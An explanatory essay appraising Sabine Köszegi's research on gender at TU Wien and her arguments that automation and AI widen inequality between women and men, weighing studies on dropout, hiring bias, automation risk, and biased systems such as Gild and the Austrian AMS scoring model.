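# Sabine Köszegi on gender, diversity and bias in artificial intelligence

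## Köszegi's research on women at a technical university

Sabine Theresia Köszegi is professor of labour science and organisation at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna. She studies how organisations treat women and men differently, and has also advised governments on artificial intelligence for about a decade. She argues that AI systems carry gender bias, treating or representing people of different genders differently in ways the task does not justify. She also argues that automation widens inequality between women and men at work, and that both problems get worse because so few women build AI. These arguments draw on her earlier research in Vienna on women in technical professions, which examined segregation at work. She later described how this segregation and biased technology reinforce each other, and called this a vicious circle of digital inequality.

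Köszegi has held her chair since 2009. Her TU Wien staff profile, *Sabine Theresia Köszegi*, lists her advisory posts. She belonged to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, contributed to the 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, and chaired the Austrian Council on Robotics and AI. She sits on the Austrian government's AI Advisory Board and chairs the AI ethics board of Austria's UNESCO commission. In 2020 she won the Käthe Leichter State Prize for gender research.

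Köszegi's research unit starts from the sociologist Joan Acker's 1990 argument that organisations are themselves gendered. TU Wien's *Organization, Gender & Diversity*, the unit's account of its programme, describes the distinction between male and female as running through an organisation's structures, norms and daily routines. This differs from the view that organisations are neutral and that inequality enters from outside, through a few prejudiced managers or the choices women make. If Acker is right, removing those managers would not be enough to end inequality, because it would persist through ideas of what a good engineer looks like or the habit of promoting people one gets on with. The unit uses Acker's premise to explain why segregation and pay gaps have persisted despite anti-discrimination law.

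Between 2010 and 2013, Köszegi studied why her own university, TU Wien, was losing women. The rectorate had commissioned the research. *Leaky Pipeline*, the project's executive summary by Köszegi, Günther and colleagues, describes two kinds of segregation. Horizontal segregation meant that women and men chose different subjects. Women made up 8.4% of electrical engineering students, for example. Vertical segregation meant that women's share fell as rank rose. In architecture, women were half of the beginners and 17% of the professors. The title refers to this fall in women's share from one career stage to the next, which school outreach and mentoring had not stopped.

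### Dropping out

Elisabeth Günther examined whether women abandon their studies more often than men. Earlier studies had hinted that they do, but there was no sound analysis of the whole university. Günther started with 104,596 enrolments between 1998 and 2010, discarded those without a completed exam, and merged the rest into records for 48,773 people. The analysis concentrates on the 36,317 people, about three quarters of the total, who had qualified for university in Austria.

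The method was logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome differ between two groups while holding constant other factors such as subject, age and nationality. The odds of dropping out are the share who drop out divided by the share who don't. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference in these odds between women and men.

| Group | Outcome | Odds ratio, women to men | Women's rate if the men's were 50% |
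|---|---|---|---|
| Diploma students starting 1998/99–2000/01 | Dropping out rather than graduating | 1.303 | 57% |
| Bachelor's students starting 2006/07–2008/09 | Dropping out rather than continuing or graduating | 1.5 | 60% |
| Trainee teachers starting 1998 | Dropping out rather than graduating | 0.582 | 37% |
| Bachelor's graduates | Leaving TU Wien rather than starting a master's there | 1.769 | 64% |
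| Diploma graduates | Leaving TU Wien after the degree | 1.367 | 58% |

The last column is only an illustration. It matters because the executive summary describes women's dropout rate as about 30% higher than men's, apparently treating an odds ratio as a ratio of rates. If half the men drop out, their odds of dropping out are 1 and the women's are 1.303, which gives a women's dropout rate of 57% (1.303 divided by 2.303). That is seven percentage points higher than the men's rate, or about 13% higher in relative terms. If only one man in ten dropped out, the women's rate would be 12.6%, and "30% higher" would be nearly right. The more common dropping out is, the more the 30% figure exaggerates the difference. The odds ratio of 1.303 also applies only to Austrian-schooled diploma students from three entry years who had enrolled in a single subject, not to the whole student body.

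The gap in dropout between women and men persists, even in the newer bachelor's degrees. Among trainee teachers at the same university, however, women had much lower odds of quitting than men, so whatever makes women leave TU Wien does not affect all of them equally. Stereotypes could explain this, since people tend to see teaching as women's work and engineering as men's. It could be explained about equally well by different sorts of people choosing the two courses. Enrolment records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

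### Getting an interview

Christina Keinert, who later published as Keinert-Kisin, studied hiring. She first analysed 600 advertisements for academic posts at TU Wien from 2006 to 2010. The advertisements asked for subject knowledge but hardly mentioned social or personal skills, and only a quarter explained what the job involved. That leaves a selection panel a lot of room to decide for itself what the ideal candidate is like.

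Keinert then ran an experiment to see how people fill it in. Professors, lecturers responsible for staff, and students from three faculties each received six CVs, three from women and three from men, with differing qualifications. They chose three applicants to interview, ranked them and wrote down their reasons. Keinert varied whether the application revealed gender, whether participants felt pressure to pick someone who would fit in socially, and whether the instructions reminded them of equal-treatment law.

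Participants rated women worse and men better when they could see the applicants' gender. Pressure to choose a compatible colleague made the discrimination worse. The legal reminder hardly changed anything, which suggests that employers can't rely on an equal opportunity statement in a job advertisement. Keinert argues that law has little effect on a bias people don't notice in themselves, and even less when the decision-makers benefit from it, because men tend to find all-male groups pleasant to work in.

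The executive summary gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. Keinert-Kisin and Köszegi (2015), in *Impact of Organizational Context on Gendered Recruiting Decisions*, give a sample of 296 and report that even experienced decision-makers ranked women for interview significantly less often. Keinert-Kisin's book *Corporate Social Responsibility and Discrimination* (2016) adds that 30% of the participants were high-level decision-makers. If the sample is the same, that is about 90 people, a respectable number for this kind of research, and the other 200 or so included students. Austrian newspapers had reported the finding in June 2011, with headlines, listed in TU Wien's *Media Articles*, saying that the university prefers men. However, the experiment showed how people at TU Wien sorted six CVs and did not examine real appointments.

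American researchers have run similar experiments, with conflicting results. Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues (2012), in *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students*, found the same bias towards men when science faculty judged applicants for a post as laboratory manager. Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci then found the opposite for professorships. *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring* (Ceci and Williams, 2015) describes an experiment in which 873 American faculty in engineering, economics, biology and psychology ranked finalists for an assistant professorship. The leading man and woman both scored 9.5 out of 10, and faculty preferred the woman by about two to one. Only male economists showed no preference. In a follow-up with 252 faculty, the preference disappeared when the woman scored 9.3 and two men scored 9.5.

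Unlike Keinert, Ceci and Williams can also cite data on real hiring. At 89 American research universities, women made up 11% of applicants for posts in electrical engineering and 32% of those hired. These figures alone don't show favouritism, because the few women who apply may be unusually good. In Forschung & Lehre (2016), the psychologist Nora Schütte raised the standard concern about the experiments, that people's answers on a questionnaire may not match their decisions in a real appointment.

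Later evidence has mostly supported Ceci and Williams. Honeycutt and colleagues repeated the laboratory-manager study with larger samples in *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?* and found smaller effects, this time in women's favour. Unsafe Science's *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than against Women in Faculty Hiring* collects further experiments with the same result, including a Nordic one with 775 participants, though it is hardly a neutral list because its author also co-authored that replication. The closest comparison to Vienna comes from Germany. For *Gender biases in assistant professor recruitment* (2025), Solga, Rusconi and Hofmeister had 1,857 professors at German universities rate applicants in 2020. The professors rated women slightly higher in every discipline, including mathematics and physics.

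Several explanations could reconcile this with Keinert's result, and more than one may be true. Ceci and Williams cite a meta-analysis by Amanda Koch and colleagues in which evaluators in male-dominated jobs marked women down by 0.29 standard deviations when applicants looked average or hard to judge, but by almost nothing when they were plainly excellent. A finalist rated 9.5 out of 10 fits the second description, but six mixed CVs may not. Length of exposure may also matter. Solga and colleagues think that years of gender policy in German universities have taught professors to suppress prejudice, which would be a stronger influence than Keinert's one-off reminder. Outside universities, the older pattern persists. Galos and Coppock (2023) reanalysed hiring experiments by occupation and found that employers favour men in male-dominated occupations and women in female-dominated ones.

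The experiment is decent evidence that people at a technical university around 2010 marked women down when comparing CVs, but poor evidence that professors in German-speaking countries do so now when they fill a professorship. The larger and more recent German study should count for more on that question.

### Aggression

Eva Zedlacher's part of the project started from the plausible expectation that an engineering faculty might resemble, in milder form, male domains such as the military and top management, where research had found more bullying of women. Köszegi had worked on one such study, on the Austrian army. The proposed explanation was that all-male units develop "hypermasculine" values that go with aggression and hostility to women.

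Zedlacher surveyed academic and other staff in three faculties (architecture and planning, electrical engineering, and physics) and two administrative units, the IT service and the main library. She counted aggression as bullying only if it occurred at least once a week for at least six months. By that measure, 2.7% of staff were victims, which is low for a university. Women scientists did not suffer more aggression than their male colleagues, so Zedlacher rejected her hypothesis that they would.

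The share of women in a department did not have the expected effect either. Staff in architecture, a faculty with many women, reported significantly more aggression than staff in electrical engineering. Perceptions of arbitrary power were also especially common in architecture and physics. These differences depended on the local culture of each unit, regardless of who worked there.

A survey of current staff misses anyone who has already been driven out, and at a rate of 2.7% the number of actual victims must have been small. The result is still clearly negative, and Köszegi and colleagues reported it as such. It narrows what "gendered organisation" can mean at TU Wien. Women there may have been underrated or passed over, but the survey does not support the idea that men were attacking them. The executive summary's overall verdict, that the results show how deeply discrimination runs through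 the university, is based on the other three parts.

### Token status

For the last part, Marita Haas interviewed women who were studying or working at TU Wien and women who had left. She asked them to tell their whole life story, with only the opening question scripted. The interviews lasted one and a half to three hours each and produced about 780 pages of transcript.

The stories fell into two types. Some women presented their lives as ordinary and shrugged off discrimination, while others told longer and more emotional stories about being different. Their careers were similar. The women came from educated families, often with their father as a role model, and a male professor then noticed their work and supported them from the diploma thesis through the doctorate towards the habilitation, the qualification for a professorship in German-speaking countries. Careers stalled when a woman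 had no such sponsor or fell out with him. Haas concluded that only women with such a sponsor succeed at TU Wien. But she interviewed no men, and academic careers in Austria may well depend on a sponsor for everybody, so it is unclear how much of the pattern is due to gender.

*Breaking Patterns?* (Haas, Koeszegi and Zedlacher, 2016) extended the analysis with 15 life stories and the concept of token status. The concept comes from Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who argued in 1977 that a member of a small minority in a group stands out, has fewer chances to make contacts, and is judged as a representative of that minority. Haas and colleagues found two coping strategies. In the similarity strategy, a woman adapts fully to the masculine norms of her field and explains careers by merit. In the difference strategy, she stresses that she is unlike the men and has to fight for equal treatment.

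On the LSE Business Review blog, they illustrate the second with "Irene", a biochemist who had more international publications than any peer in her department, but a male colleague got the tenure-track post. Her supervisor told her that the colleague was "an undefined factor" better and, as a man, would find it easier to balance private life with an academic career. If the account is accurate, it is a very clear case of the bias Keinert was trying to measure.

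Haas and colleagues conclude that neither strategy breaks the pattern, since both leave masculine norms unchallenged. This is a sharp observation about a double bind, but it is nearly unfalsifiable as they use it. They count a woman's statement that gender shaped her career as evidence that gender matters, and they also count her denial, which they interpret as adaptation. They may often be right, but some women may be correct that gender didn't shape their careers, and researchers can't identify those women with this method.

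Kanter's idea can be tested more firmly. If scarcity holds women back, their careers should go worst in the fields where they are fewest, and Hizli, Mösching and colleagues (2023) name computer science as one such field. The same Zurich group had already tested this in *Bericht zum Forschungsauftrag «Leaky Pipeline»* (Osterloh, Rost and colleagues, 2022), which covered 67 fields at the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich. For each field they calculated a "leak", defined as women's share of bachelor's degrees minus their share of full professorships. The leak grew with the share of women at the start, with a correlation of 0.82. In medicine, women took 57% of bachelor's degrees and held 11% of full professorships. In computer science at ETH Zurich, they took 9% of bachelor's degrees and held 10% of full professorships. Osterloh and colleagues consider the token hypothesis refuted. TU Wien's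 own numbers look similar. Women's share in architecture fell by 33 percentage points between first-year students and professors, while in electrical engineering it could fall by at most 8.4.

Part of the correlation is built into the measure, because a field that starts with 8% women can't leak more than eight percentage points. When the losses are measured as a proportion of the starting share, the pattern is much less clear. Economics at the University of Zurich began with 29% women and lost 86% of that share, while psychology began with 80% and lost half. The measure also compares recent graduates with professors who graduated decades ago, so a field that women entered recently will show a large leak even if none of them leave. A second calculation gives the Zurich group's argument better support. Their model predicts that in a field where men take 90% of the degrees, women's chance of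 a full professorship is about three times what their share would suggest.

Osterloh and colleagues propose self-selection as an explanation for the pattern. They suggest that women who want a traditional division of labour at home tend to choose subjects with many women and give up academic careers after the doctorate, while women who choose physics or engineering have mostly decided against that kind of life already. Another explanation is the "glass escalator", by which men in female-dominated fields rise faster than the women around them. Osterloh and colleagues call self-selection a hypothesis for later research and say that their data can't establish causes. They also list weaker networks and implicit sexism among the obstacles women face in every field, so their report contradicts Köszegi less than it may seem to. Their pipeline also begins with the bachelor's degree, so it leaves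 out the students Günther counted, who had left before getting one.

In the Zurich figures, women made up 60% of biology's bachelor's graduates but 20% of its full professors. This weakens the argument that women's careers will improve once a field has enough women.

### One university, then and now

In the study of TU Wien around 2010, Günther's part is the most reliable, because it used the records of the whole university and hardly depends on who agreed to take part. It shows that women in those cohorts left more often than men, but not why. The other three parts describe particular people in particular faculties. They can show that a mechanism exists, for instance that a visible female name lowers an applicant's ranking, but not how common it is at other universities, let alone in companies. Köszegi's use of four methods helps here, because interviews alone would not have produced the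 finding on aggression, which complicates the interview results.

A 2026 survey, *What about Equality?*, covered TU Wien's faculty of mechanical and industrial engineering, to which Köszegi's institute belongs. Schadauer and Neuhauser carried it out for FORBA, a Viennese institute for research on working life. The faculty's women's network initiated the survey and helped pay for it. Of the 193 respondents, 98 were women and 87 were men. Most women in the faculty often find themselves in a tiny minority, so these figures suggest that women were more willing to respond. The survey's percentages describe only those who replied and probably overstate how common bad experiences are in the faculty.

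About 40% of the women had experienced discrimination there because of their gender, most of them "sometimes", compared with 9% of the men. In the previous twelve months, 63% of the women had often or very often been in a token situation, as one of very few women in a project or study group. Among everyone who described such a situation, about half felt they stood out because of it, but only 27% found it unpleasant.

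The survey also produced a result similar to Zedlacher's. A larger share of women than men called the general climate good (76% against 66%), but women more often reported having their competence doubted. In the past year, 46% of women had been made to feel at least once that they must work harder than others to be taken seriously, compared with 8% of men, and 45% had received unrequested explanations of things they were expert in, compared with 4% of men. Among students, 27 of 57 women and nine of 49 men had at some time thought of quitting because of discrimination, though 13 of those women had done so only rarely. Nearly 94% of all the students who answered still expected to finish their degree.

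## The argument that AI widens inequality between women and men at work

At TU Wien, Köszegi had studied how women and men end up in different subjects and at different ranks. She then turned to AI's effect on that pattern across the labour market. In *A gender perspective on artificial intelligence and jobs* (2022), a working paper for the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, Estrella Gomez-Herrera and Köszegi describe the vicious circle of digital inequality, in which AI draws on existing inequality and adds to it. They cautiously forecast that AI will "somewhat further exacerbate" inequality at work, through more segregation and a wider pay gap.

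Köszegi was less guarded in 2025, when she presented the model at an Austrian ministry's dialogue with NGOs. On the concluding slide of *Teufelskreis der digitalen Chancenungleichheit* ("vicious circle of unequal digital opportunity"), she asks whether AI reinforces gender discrimination and answers yes three times. On work, she drops the earlier "somewhat" and says that women run a significantly higher risk of automation because their jobs contain more routine tasks, and that automation is widening the pay gap.

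### The six links

Köszegi's slides mostly give a figure for each link in the argument without explaining how one leads to the next, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. The circle begins with stereotypes about what women and men are good at, and with unpaid work, of which women in Europe do 2.6 times as much as men. Girls who grow up with these expectations lose confidence in technical subjects and choose others. *Peers, parents, and self-perceptions* (Adamecz, 2025) confirms the confidence gap, describing a difference in maths performance that is small and shrinking worldwide, but a large difference in how good pupils think they are. Boys overrate themselves and girls underrate themselves even when their abilities are equal, which puts girls off careers that need a lot of maths.

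Women and men study different subjects, which leads them to different occupations and ranks, and so to different pay. Köszegi puts the EU's gender pay gap at 14.1%. Because women and men do different tasks at work, automation threatens their jobs to different degrees, and she expects women to lose more. Women who don't work with new technology also miss the chance to learn it, which shuts them out of better jobs. Whelan, Brosnan and McGuinness (2026) found in *The Gender Gap in Digital Skills at Work* that women across Europe are significantly less likely than men to do advanced digital tasks at work. If few women build AI and its training data show women in traditional roles, algorithms also reproduce the stereotypes that started the circle.

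In October 2021 Köszegi gave an example on a Bruegel podcast, *Is tech redefining the workplace for women*, with the Bruegel researcher Laura Nurski. According to TU Wien's summary of the conversation, *How new tech is changing the world of work*, she argued that men take more of the jobs in care as the work becomes more technical. She said women then move back into work that depends on social skills, which pays less and carries less prestige. In this example, one new technology could increase segregation, the pay gap and women's exclusion from technology at once. The summary gives no figures for how often this happens.

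Policy could break the circle at several points. To address unpaid work, the OECD (2025) recommends childcare, long-term care, paid family leave and flexible working. It also recommends pay transparency to address the wage gap. In education, a randomised trial by Grosch, Haeckl and Kocher (2022) found that a web application for elementary-school children raised girls' interest in science and technology. This is encouraging, although interest at that age may not lead to an engineering degree.

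Gomez-Herrera and Köszegi also summarise policy guidance, and Köszegi has publicly argued for several remedies. On the podcast, she wanted schools to build girls' technical confidence early and to develop boys' social skills, and society to value social skills more highly. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a lecture to the Austrian trade union GPA, Koeszegi (2023) called for retraining, efforts to keep people in work, industry-specific measures, and programmes to bring women into technical fields. She has since suggested that Austria's public employment service, the AMS, offer training to close the gender gap in AI skills.

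The remedies are sensible whether or not AI widens inequality. Köszegi relies mainly on one study of pay and one of automation risk to show that it does. The size of these effects matters as well as their direction, because a self-reinforcing cycle can still die out if each round adds less than the one before.

### Robots and the pay gap

According to the 2025 slides, automation by AI increases pay inequality, and a 10% rise in automation widens the gender pay gap by 1.8%. Köszegi credits the figure to Aksoy, Özcan and Philipp (2020). *Robots and the Gender Pay Gap in Europe* covers industrial robots, the programmable machines that weld, assemble and pack, between 2006 and 2014, not AI. Köszegi's union lecture correctly mentions "robotisation" in one line but attributes the 1.8% to "AI automation" a few lines later.

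Aksoy and colleagues used earnings data on 28 million workers in 20 European countries, covering eight branches of manufacturing and four other industries. They compared growth in robots per worker with changes in what they call the conditional pay gap. This is the difference in earnings between women and men of similar age in the same country, industry and broad occupation, and in firms of similar size.

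A simple comparison of robot adoption and pay gaps could mislead, because a change in demand for women's labour might itself lead a firm to buy robots. Aksoy and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts robot adoption and should affect the pay gap only through it. Their instrument was the share of each industry's United States working hours in 1980 that was spent in occupations robots could replace by 2012. European industries with a high share bought more robots as robot prices fell. The method is reasonable, provided these industries did not differ in some other way that also changed women's relative pay.

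Both women and men earned more after robots arrived, but men in medium- and high-skilled occupations gained most, which widened the pay gap. The 1.8% increase is relative, so a gap of 14.1% would become about 14.4%, not 15.9%. Robots per worker grew by 47% on average over the eight years, which would add roughly one percentage point to the gap. These sums are only illustrative, because they apply an estimate for the conditional gap in a few industries to the overall gap in the EU. Aksoy and colleagues consider the effect sizeable and compare it with the roughly 2% fall in the raw pay gap that followed the introduction of national minimum wages.

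In countries where inequality between women and men was already low, robots had no statistically significant effect on the pay gap. King's College London's *Workplace automation has sizeable negative impact on pay gap* adds that the gap did not increase markedly in the mostly western European countries that outsource production. Köszegi mentions on the slides that the effect appears mainly in very unequal countries, but leaves that condition out of her conclusion. The pay gap in the 20 countries had also been falling since 2006, so other factors outweighed the effect of robots.

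The estimate probably doesn't carry over to AI. Industrial robots replace physical strength, and the unskilled workers they displace are more often men. Office computers may be a better guide to software that writes and calculates. The studies that Aksoy and colleagues review found that computers narrowed the pay gap, partly because they took routine tasks out of women's jobs. The mechanism may carry over, though. If new technology mostly raises the productivity of senior technical staff, and most of them are men, the gap will widen. This is a good reason to expect a wider gap from AI, but it doesn't measure AI's actual effect.

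### Routine work

The second study comes from the International Monetary Fund. Brussevich, Dabla-Norris and Khalid (2019), in *Is Technology Widening the Gender Gap*, used an OECD survey in which adults in 30 countries described what they do at work. From the answers they calculated each worker's routine task intensity, a measure of how far a job consists of repeatable, rule-following tasks:

routine task intensity = routine − abstract − manual

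The routine part covers work that offers little freedom or chance to learn, and work with the hands and fingers. The abstract part covers tasks such as writing reports, negotiating and solving complex problems. The manual part covers long hours of physical work. Each part runs from 0 to 1, and Brussevich and colleagues rescaled the final score to the same range. Women averaged 0.52 and men 0.46, a difference of 13%.

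Women scored 0.04 higher than men on the routine part of the index, 0.08 lower on the abstract part and 0.07 lower on the manual part. The index subtracts the abstract and manual parts, so only about a fifth of the gap comes from routine tasks. The rest arises because women do less analytical work and less heavy physical work, which the usual summary that women do more routine work leaves out. Some of the routine items are also poor guides to automation. A nurse who can't choose her working hours gets a higher routine score, but a fixed rota does not make nursing any easier to automate.

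Occupation accounts for only about 13% of the gap. Most of the gap is between women and men in the same broad occupation, who report doing different tasks. This finding fits poorly with the vicious circle, in which segregated occupations produce the unequal risk. However, the occupational categories are broad and may hide segregation into narrower jobs.

Brussevich and colleagues estimated the risk of automation starting from well-known estimates by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. Machine-learning experts had labelled some occupations as automatable or not, and a statistical model extended their judgements to 702 occupations. Because two people with the same job title may do quite different work, Brussevich and colleagues then estimated a probability of automation for each person in the survey, using their tasks, education and other characteristics. They counted anyone with a probability of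 at least 70% as at high risk of displacement within two decades.

By this measure, 11% of women and 9% of men were at high risk, a statistically significant but small difference. In absolute numbers, more men than women were at high risk, about 28 million compared with 26 million. In her slides, Köszegi cites only the 11% and credits it to a 2020 work by Buligescu, although it is the headline result of the IMF study.

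The gap between women and men also varied widely between countries. Women in Japan were three times as likely as men to be at high risk. The shares were about equal in France, Britain and the United States, while men faced the greater risk in Sweden and Finland. The gaps were smaller among younger workers. Education mattered far more than gender. Among workers with no more than lower secondary education, nearly half of women and under 40% of men were at high risk, compared with less than 1% of workers with a bachelor's degree.

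Brussevich and colleagues also tried an index of how suitable jobs are for machine learning, which is closer to AI. It put 27% of women and 7% of men at high risk, which supports Köszegi's case far more strongly than the result she cites. But the average scores were almost identical, at 3.47 for women and 3.45 for men, and the cut-off for high risk was just above them. With a cut-off so close to the averages, a small difference in scores can put many more women than men in the high-risk group.

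### Exposure to generative AI

All of this predates generative AI, which writes text and software and so affects the graduates whom the IMF study classed as safe. In an interview in DIW Wochenbericht (2026), the weekly report of the German economic institute DIW, Virginia Sondergeld says that generative AI affects knowledge work most. AI can wholly or partly replace more than 83% of the skills used in software development and more than 70% of those used in accounting.

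Researchers now tend to measure AI exposure, meaning how far a job's tasks overlap with what AI can do. Exposure does not show whether AI will replace workers or help them. *The AI Gender Trap*, from the United Nations University, reports figures from the 2025 index of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. In high-income countries, the index places 9.6% of women's jobs and 3.5% of men's in the highest-risk group.

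| Measure of high risk | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Automation probability of at least 70%, 30 countries (Brussevich and colleagues) | 10.7% | 8.8% |
| High suitability for machine learning, same survey (Brussevich and colleagues) | 27.0% | 6.7% |
| Highest exposure to generative AI, high-income countries (ILO) | 9.6% | 3.5% |

Clerical work probably explains much of the ILO's result. In the IMF survey, 20% of employed women and 8% of employed men had clerical jobs. In a July 2025 interview with the AMS, *Aber die positive Botschaft ist*, Köszegi similarly predicted that AI would first take over simple office tasks, like those that secretaries, clerks and assistants do.

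Other studies find no such gap. The OECD estimates that women and men are roughly equally exposed to AI overall, and that men are more likely to hold jobs at high risk from automation of all kinds. In *Transformationspotenzial durch KI betrifft ebenso Männer wie Frauen auf dem Arbeitsmarkt*, Sondergeld, Wrohlich and Redelings concluded that AI could transform men's work in Germany as much as women's.

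These results are compatible with the ILO's, because the average can be equal for women and men while women make up most of those with the highest scores. The ranking also depends on what researchers count, since software development, a mostly male occupation, comes first in the German study. The evidence supports Köszegi's warning about women in offices but is much more mixed for women in general. Even the ILO's index places nine in ten women outside its highest-risk group.

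### Lost jobs, changed jobs or better jobs

The disagreement is about what happens to people in exposed jobs, who may lose those jobs, keep them in a different form, or move to better ones. Only job loss clearly fits Köszegi's forecast, and an exposure index doesn't show which outcome will follow. Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues (2025), in *A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI*, studied six economies and found that women in most of them were more likely to work in exposed occupations. They took this to mean that women were both more likely to benefit and more vulnerable to disruption.

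Some historical evidence supports the hopeful outcome. Cortés, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Automation and Gender*, followed automation in the United States over four decades. In 1980, women were more likely than men to work in occupations at high risk of automation, which is a premise of the vicious circle argument. But women then moved into high-skill, high-wage occupations faster than men did. To test whether automation was the cause, Cortés and colleagues compared local labour markets whose older industries had left them more or less exposed to it. Where exposure was greater, more women left routine work for skilled jobs, more young people, especially women, went to college, and occupations became less segregated. Cortés and colleagues suggest that women had an advantage in social skills, which became more valuable as machines took over routine tasks.

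This is the best evidence against the circle, because automation reduced the segregation that Köszegi expects it to increase. It also conflicts with her example from the care sector, in which women's social skills keep them in badly paid work.

A European study supports the same conclusion for AI itself. *AI and women's employment in Europe*, which the European Central Bank and America's National Bureau of Economic Research both published in 2025, found a positive relation between exposure to AI and women's employment. This is weaker evidence than the American study, because occupations may adopt AI and hire more women for unrelated reasons. The European study also dates from early 2025, so it can cover little of the period since generative AI came into wide use.

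Women may not be able to escape automation the way American women did before. That escape depended on skilled jobs that computers couldn't do, and generative AI now affects many of those. It also took decades and came partly from daughters going to college rather than their mothers changing occupation, which does little for a 55-year-old clerk without a degree. Brussevich and colleagues found the greatest risk among older and less educated women, so women as a group could gain while these women lose their jobs.

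There are signs that exposure to AI is starting to leave some people without work. In her 2026 slides, *Der überflüssige Mensch* ("The superfluous human"), Köszegi cites an analysis of American payroll data by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 13% in relative terms, and that employers had mainly employed fewer people rather than paid them less. This counts against the view that exposure only changes jobs. But the figure combines women and men, and exposed occupations include software development as well as office work, so we can't tell from it whether women are losing more work. To find out, researchers would need to follow women and men separately as they leave exposed jobs and see where they go.

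The ILO itself expects AI to transform most exposed jobs rather than replace them, as ITPro's *Women are three times more likely to lose jobs to AI* acknowledges despite its headline. Köszegi agrees that every job will change, but in the AMS interview she gave a good reason not to find this reassuring. She described a nurse who spends four hours of a ten-hour shift on documentation, which AI might cut to one. Ideally the nurse would spend the other three with her patients, but because nurses are so scarce, Köszegi thinks it more likely that each will have to look after more people. The nurse would also lose the quiet desk time in which she recovers from the emotional strain of the work. She would have the same job and wage as before, so the change would not show up in employment figures or the pay gap.

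## The argument that AI systems reproduce gender bias behind an appearance of objectivity

The software itself is part of the vicious circle. In an August 2023 statement for the German debate portal Meinungsbarometer.info, published in *Kennen Algorithmen Geschlechter?* ("Do algorithms know gender?"), Köszegi argues that developers building an algorithm must turn a practical problem into a formal one and give it a goal. In doing so, they decide who and what counts as relevant. These social judgements matter as much as the data, but the word "algorithm" hides the people who made them. Cultural and political values translated into mathematics then look like neutral calculation, which Köszegi calls an illusion of objectivity. The illusion matters because people tend to trust a supposedly objective system more than a person, whom they know to be emotional, prejudiced and fallible.

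The argument is strongest on accountability. An applicant who suspects a manager of prejudice can at least complain about the manager, but one who receives a low score has nobody to argue with, even though people chose everything that went into it. The claim about trust is the weakest, because Köszegi cites no study for it. It is plausible for a recruiter who sees only a finished ranking, but less so for one who has watched the software make silly mistakes.

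### One hiring system, stage by stage

Köszegi names five stages at which bias can enter: conception, development, implementation, use and evaluation. Gild, an online platform for hiring programmers, shows how this can happen. Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi of the business school Berkeley Haas describe its design in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Their account covers the first two stages, and the description of the other three below continues the example hypothetically.

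At the conception stage, Gild had to define a good programmer. Besides CVs, it looked at how integral a candidate was to the online programming community. Someone who writes excellent code at work and then goes home to look after children scores badly by that definition.

Gild measured this standing by the time people spent sharing and developing code on sites such as GitHub. Women have less time for this because they do more unpaid care work, and some use male identities online to avoid harassment. The system ranked women systematically lower. It could do this without data on gender because time on GitHub acted as a proxy, a feature that indirectly reveals gender.

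Suppose an employer implements the system so that recruiters see only the top 20 candidates. A small difference in scores then determines whether anyone reads a woman's application. A recruiter who trusts the list won't look for the candidate ranked 21st. The employer evaluates the system by checking how well its new programmers perform, and if they do well, the software looks accurate, but the employer learns nothing about the women it never interviewed. If the developers then train the next version on those hires, the original definition of a good programmer will appear to be supported by data.

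### The figures Köszegi cites

To show that such cases are common, Köszegi cites an analysis of 133 systems from 1988 to 2021 by a Berkeley Haas research centre. She reports that an "alarmingly high" 44.2% had a gender bias and about a quarter had both gender and racial bias. But Smith and Rustagi, who did the analysis, chose the systems because they were biased. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they describe their sample as "around 133 biased systems". Their public list, the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender & Leadership's *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise collects "examples of documented bias".

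Among AI systems already known to be biased, 59 had a gender bias and the rest had some other kind. The figure therefore doesn't show how many AI systems in general are biased against women. Like Köszegi, UN News (2026) left out the word "biased" and reported the result as coming from "a study of 133 AI systems".

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has a similar limitation. In her 2025 slides for the Austrian ministry BMFWF, Köszegi cites about 1,000 reported incidents by May 2025, with discrimination and toxic content among the most frequent types. The number of reports can rise because AI does more harm, because more people use it, or because journalists pay more attention. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many systems were in use and how many incidents went unreported. The category also combines all kinds of discrimination with offensive content.

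Köszegi also quotes the 2018 report in which the research institute AI Now declared the debate about harm and bias in AI systems settled. That is fair if the question is whether biased systems exist. The Gender Shades project, which Smith and Rustagi cite, found that commercial facial-analysis systems misclassified 35% of darker-skinned women but 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A measured error rate like this is much better evidence than a tally of bad cases. But a report from 2018 can't establish how common bias is now, or which groups it favors in systems that companies built later.

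### The Austrian job service's scoring model

The AMS planned to score unemployed people by their chances of finding work. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published an example of the equation, which makes it unusually easy to see what the model did with gender. In the short-term version, success meant at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months. The model started from a constant of 0.10 and added or subtracted a number for each characteristic. It then converted the total into a probability:

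chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

The reference person was a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, compulsory schooling at most, no health problems or care duties, a service job, a steady work history and a home in a favourable region. The table changes only one or two of these characteristics.

| Person | Score | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Reference man | 0.10 | 52% |
| The same person as a woman | 0.10 − 0.14 = −0.04 | 49% |
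| The same woman with care duties | −0.04 − 0.15 = −0.19 | 45% |
| Reference man, but aged 50 or over | 0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60 | 35% |

The coefficient of −0.14 multiplies the odds of success by 0.87, so a woman's odds in the model were 13% lower than those of an otherwise identical man. If she also had care duties, they were 25% lower. Gender had a smaller effect than age, health or region. The largest coefficients were for employment history, which a document published by epicenter.works also identifies as the strongest factor.

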